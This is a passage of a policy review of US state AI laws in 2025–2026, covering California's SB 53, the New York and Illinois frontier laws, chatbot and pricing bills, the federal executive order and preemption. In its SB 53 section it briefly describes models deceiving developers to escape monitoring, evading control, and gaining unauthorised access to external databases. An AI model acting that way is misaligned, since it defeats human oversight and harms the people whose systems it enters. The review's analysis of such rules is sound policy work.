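The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depend on whether a company is a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

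| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Write, publish and follow one |
| Report at a model's release | Basic facts, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and outside evaluators' role |
| Internal use of models | No regular report | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
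| Safety incidents | Report to the state | Same duty |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | Anonymous internal channel |

The law centres on the framework, in which the company explains how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews those measures before release. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

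"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

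Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

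A model that broke into another company's database without injuring anyone or deceiving anyone at its developer would probably fall outside all of this. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases since it passed. They want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

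The bill kept its original subject, whistleblower protection, which covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't stop them from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or punish them for doing so. Employees can seek a court order against the company and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

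Stauss, Kye and Le (2025), in *California Transparency in Frontier AI Act Signed Into Law*, wrote that the two thresholds probably limit the law to "global-scale tech corporations". The team's weekly updates still use that phrase for frontier bills in general. The phrase fits the safety framework requirement and the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers, but it fits the law's other requirements less well. A start-up with modest revenue that trained a big enough model would still have to publish a report when releasing it, report incidents and respect whistleblower protections.

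The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The fine alone is unlikely to deter much, though a company may worry more about being caught breaking a published safety promise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act moved towards the California model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Stauss's team reported in January 2026 that the amending bill, S 8828, had passed the Senate. An audit requirement had also been removed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal to months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence".

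Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it brings back audits by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond California and New York. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

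The auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so one with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Still, an outside check is worth having because California relies heavily on companies' own accounts of what they do.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, finds that the three states' laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, suggests that the three laws look deliberately coordinated. But Illinois legislators could have written a similar law without coordination, by copying two laws that governors had already been willing to sign.

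### How narrow the laws are

These laws are narrower in subject matter, since each deals with one use of AI or one kind of harm, but they can still apply to many people. A ban on sexual deepfakes binds everyone in the state. Maine's chatbot law can reach any shop with an online assistant, whereas the Colorado AI Act's main duties required little of a shop that used no AI for hiring, lending or similar decisions.

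SB 53 binds very few companies, but it covers some of the worst harms AI could cause, and it applies to a frontier model whatever its customers use it for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. The committee also called it a very light-touch approach, which is a better description because California lets each company set its own risk thresholds and safeguards, then requires it to follow what it has published.

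*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed giving the state emergency powers to shut AI systems down, along with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors). Under these proposals, the law would probably still cover only a handful of companies, but those companies would no longer write all of their own rules.

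## His forecasts and how they turned out

Few statements in these reviews are forecasts that anyone could score. Most describe bills that were already advancing or name states to watch. Stauss made the May 2026 forecasts himself, on a podcast, and his teams at the two law firms made the others.

### The outlook for 2025

Husch Blackwell advertised its 11 December 2024 webinar with a forecast that 2025 "promises to see even more state activity". The firm reasoned that federal inactivity had emboldened state lawmakers.

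The forecast came true. By MultiState's count, the number of bills nearly doubled and laws rose from 99 to 144. But the forecast would have been hard to get wrong, because the firm gave no figure and "activity" could mean bills, laws or rulemaking. The team's own totals can't confirm it, because the 2024 total of nearly 500 bills is for the full year and the 2025 total of over 400 is for only part of the year.

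The first issue of Byte Back AI, later that month, listed bills to watch but did not predict which would pass. It opened with New York's LOADinG Act, then turned to the broad bills in Connecticut, Texas and Virginia. It also included several New Jersey bills on automated decisions, including one on independent bias audits of hiring tools.

This was a reasonable watch list. New York's governor signed the LOADinG Act that month, Texas passed a weaker law, and Virginia's legislature passed a bill that the governor vetoed. That bill was not HB 747, the one carried over from 2024 that the newsletter had named. New Jersey lawmakers were still working on the subject in May 2026, when the team's LexBlog update reported a new bill against disparate impact from automated decisions.

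The list was a misleading guide to the year's laws. In 2025, no state passed a law as broad as Colorado's, and 67 of the 144 laws MultiState counted dealt with deepfakes. The newsletter's short entries further down did contain hints of the deepfake laws. Lawmakers in Arkansas, Missouri, Montana, Nevada and South Carolina had prefiled bills on AI or deepfakes in elections, and another Missouri bill dealt with intimate digital depictions.

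The issue doesn't mention companion chatbots or frontier models, the subjects of some of the best-known laws of 2025. It could hardly have covered SB 53, the frontier model bill, because Senator Wiener didn't introduce it until January. Stauss said on a May 2026 Regulatory Oversight podcast that "this time last year, I didn't know what a companion chatbot was", although his newsletter had run a feature on New York's companion chatbot bill in March 2025.

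### Chatbots, pricing and health in 2026

In its January 2026 review, Troutman Pepper Locke reported the most movement in bills on chatbots, pricing and health, which both parties were filing. On 16 February the team wrote that "2026 is looking like the year of the chatbot bill".

| Subject | Bills on 1 February | Laws enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 51 | 14 by 1 July, then at least two more in California |
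| Pricing | 62 | At least three (Maryland, Connecticut, Nebraska) |
| Health | 22 | At least two by mid-April (Tennessee, Maine), plus at least six on health insurers by July |

The team was right about chatbots. Tech Policy Press counted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products, which came from more than 100 bills. Six of the states that passed them were under full Democratic control (the governorship and both legislative chambers) and eight were under full Republican control. In 2025, only California and New York, both Democratic, had passed laws on companion chatbots.

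Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two more chatbot bills in the autumn. SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots. AB 1609, the customer service bill that had divided a committee in April, applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Other trackers made the same forecast, some of them earlier. MultiState predicted in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* a focus on companion and mental health chatbots, framed around children's safety. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose director wrote the Tech Policy Press count, had also predicted it.

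In *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum made no predictions but asked whether 2026 would be another "Year of the Chatbots" and whether lawmakers would keep relying on disclosure or begin to restrict how people, especially minors, use chatbots. Lawmakers did some of both. California's SB 1119 prohibits chatbots from simulating romantic interest with children, and Republican-backed bills elsewhere were more likely to include strong age verification.

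Stauss's most precise forecast was also about chatbots. When he recorded the May podcast, four states had passed chatbot laws that year and a Georgia bill was waiting for the governor. He guessed that "maybe three or four states" more would follow that year, which would make eight or nine in all, counting Georgia. By early June, Georgia and Connecticut had enacted laws and Colorado's legislature had passed a bill. His forecast was probably too low, although the count of 14 may include some "similar" laws that he would have left out.

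On the same podcast he warned of "troll litigation", meaning opportunistic lawsuits, under laws such as Oregon's. That law covers a chatbot that remembers users between sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a conversation on personal matters. Stauss thinks many ordinary chat features could meet these tests, and the customer service exemption covers only chatbots used "solely" for that purpose. He didn't say how many lawsuits he expected or when, so his warning is more advice to clients than a forecast that can be checked.

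#### Pricing

Pricing was the largest category but produced few laws. It included bills on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set an individual customer's price, and on software that sets rents or wages. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act (HB 895) as enacted. According to Stauss's colleague Matt Berns, the bill bans personalised pricing by food retailers and delivery services.

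Berns said the bills that made the most progress dealt with a single industry, usually groceries. New Jersey lawmakers, for instance, replaced a general ban on personalised pricing with one that covers only groceries after companies objected. Many of the bills exempt loyalty programmes and other personal discounts, because lawmakers want to stop personalised price increases, not reductions.

The bigger states were slower to act on pricing. New York's Senate passed two pricing bills in May. California's Assembly passed AB 2564, on surveillance pricing, but the bill isn't on Technology Law's list of those that reached Governor Newsom. That list is selective, but the omission suggests that the bill stalled in the Senate.

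#### Health

Health bills passed at a higher rate. Tennessee prohibited developers and deployers from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. Colorado's legislature passed two health bills in May, one of them on psychotherapy, and Louisiana's legislature passed a bill requiring health professionals to tell patients when they use an AI device to transcribe a visit.

The team's 22 bills, however, probably leave out most of the six laws that restrict how health insurers use AI, in states including Iowa and Washington. The team had stopped tracking insurance. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that counts insurance coverage decisions under health care, called health care the most active field of the year. Whether 2026 was the year of the chatbot therefore depends partly on whether laws on insurers count as health care laws.

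#### Florida and New York

In his January review, Stauss also highlighted Florida's AI Bill of Rights (S 482), which combined chatbot rules with rights for individuals and limits on technology companies' use of personal data. Governor Ron DeSantis backed it, and a Senate committee approved it 10–0. By 6 March, a week before the session was due to close, the bill had passed the Senate, according to The Framework Newsletter (2026). Stauss didn't mention Florida in May when he named the states that had passed chatbot laws, which suggests the House never passed the bill.

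The review's only unqualified prediction was that New York's S 8828, the bill amending the RAISE Act, or its companion "will pass the legislature". Orrick's April update confirms that this happened. The prediction was fairly safe because the governor had already agreed to the changes.

### The executive order

President Trump signed the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal funding. Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considers onerous, and threatened to restrict federal broadband grants to states with those laws.

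The order also names areas that future federal action should leave to the states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these include child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. Many chatbot bills aim to protect children, which explains why chatbots seemed a safe subject. Pricing isn't on the list, so supporters of pricing bills had to rely on a looser White House assurance, reported by Levy, that the administration wouldn't target laws protecting consumers.

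Politics may matter as much as the order's wording. Stauss said that using personal data to set prices has "an ick factor", and Berns linked the pricing bills to governors' concern about affordability. Lawmakers might well have chosen both subjects without the order.

In Utah, a child safety provision soon failed to prevent White House opposition to a bill that also regulated frontier developers. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers with certain chatbots to publish child protection plans. Its sponsors were Republicans, and a House committee approved it unanimously. On 16 February, the team reported that the White House had sent the Senate majority leader a letter opposing the bill. The House had not yet held a final vote. The team said this was apparently the first public test of the order's effect on state legislation.

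MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida. It also attributes Virginia lawmakers' restraint that session to the threat to broadband funding.

#### Did the order reduce state lawmaking?

In January the team saw no effect on the filing of bills. That was right for the total number of bills. In June, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more bills than in 2025.

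By May, Stauss thought the order had discouraged bills on high-risk AI like the Colorado AI Act, and he had seen very few of them. Such bills can become rare even while the total number of bills grows. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because these broad bills were already failing before it. A New Hampshire committee that voted 16–0 against one in February may simply have disliked the bill.

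The number of laws did fall. Tech Policy Press counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, down from 121 in 39 states a year earlier. Some of this decline is due to legislative calendars, not Trump. The 21 states without a new law presumably include the four whose legislatures did not meet, and ten others were still in session. That leaves about seven that had finished a session without passing an AI law.

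The threat to broadband grants does not seem to have deterred the states with the most money at stake from passing AI laws. On 1 July, states with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in this funding, and states without them had $921 million, but California, which has a large grant, was still in session. Counting California among the states with new laws changes the averages to $874 million and $780 million. Party control also made little difference, since 61 percent of fully Republican states and 69 percent of fully Democratic ones had passed AI laws.

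California has since joined the list, bringing it to at least 30 states. Newsom signed at least six AI bills after the session ended on 31 August, including one on automated decisions at work, and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. Even so, the states will probably pass fewer AI laws in 2026 than in 2025. They would have to pass 50 in the second half of 2026 to match 2025's total of 159, and they passed only 38 in the second half of 2025. MultiState forecast growth in both bills and laws for 2026, so it was right about bills but will probably be wrong about laws.

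### Federal preemption

Unlike the order, a federal law could displace state laws directly, which is called preemption. Republicans in Congress first tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. Trump signed his order days later.

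The main bipartisan proposal of 2026 was narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

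Under that wording, the draft would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Maryland's grocery law would probably remain in effect because it regulates how shops use software. It is less clear whether the draft would suspend chatbot laws, since some of their rules affect how companies design a product.

The draft met strong criticism from both parties, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that Congress was still stalled in September. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

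For now, the state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them. The administration has used the order less than it threatened to. Stauss observed in May that the Commerce Department's list, due in March, was more than a month late. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, but as of mid-June the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state itself or withhold money.

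### The 2027 sessions

On the May podcast, Stauss said the picture could look very different once New York and California had finished, and he suggested that the speakers return to discuss it. He made no forecast for 2027 or for Congress. His team's January review gives one reason to expect more bills in 2027. In it, the team warned readers not to overlook the absence of Texas, Montana and Nevada, which had considered many AI and privacy bills in 2025. All three legislatures return in 2027, as does North Dakota's.

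Texas already seems more active, with over 30 AI-related bills prefiled by 20 November 2026, compared with fifteen in late December 2024. The newer count uses MultiState's broader definition, so the real increase may be smaller.

Most states will also start a new two-year cycle, so lawmakers must refile their unfinished bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that New Jersey and Virginia are exceptions because they began their cycles in 2026. A Virginia Senate bill on AI disclosures, for example, has already been put off to 2027. The team's total for February 2027 should therefore include far fewer carried-over bills than the 300 of a year earlier. If the team keeps its current scope, it will be fairer to compare that total with the roughly 170 bills that were new in 2026.
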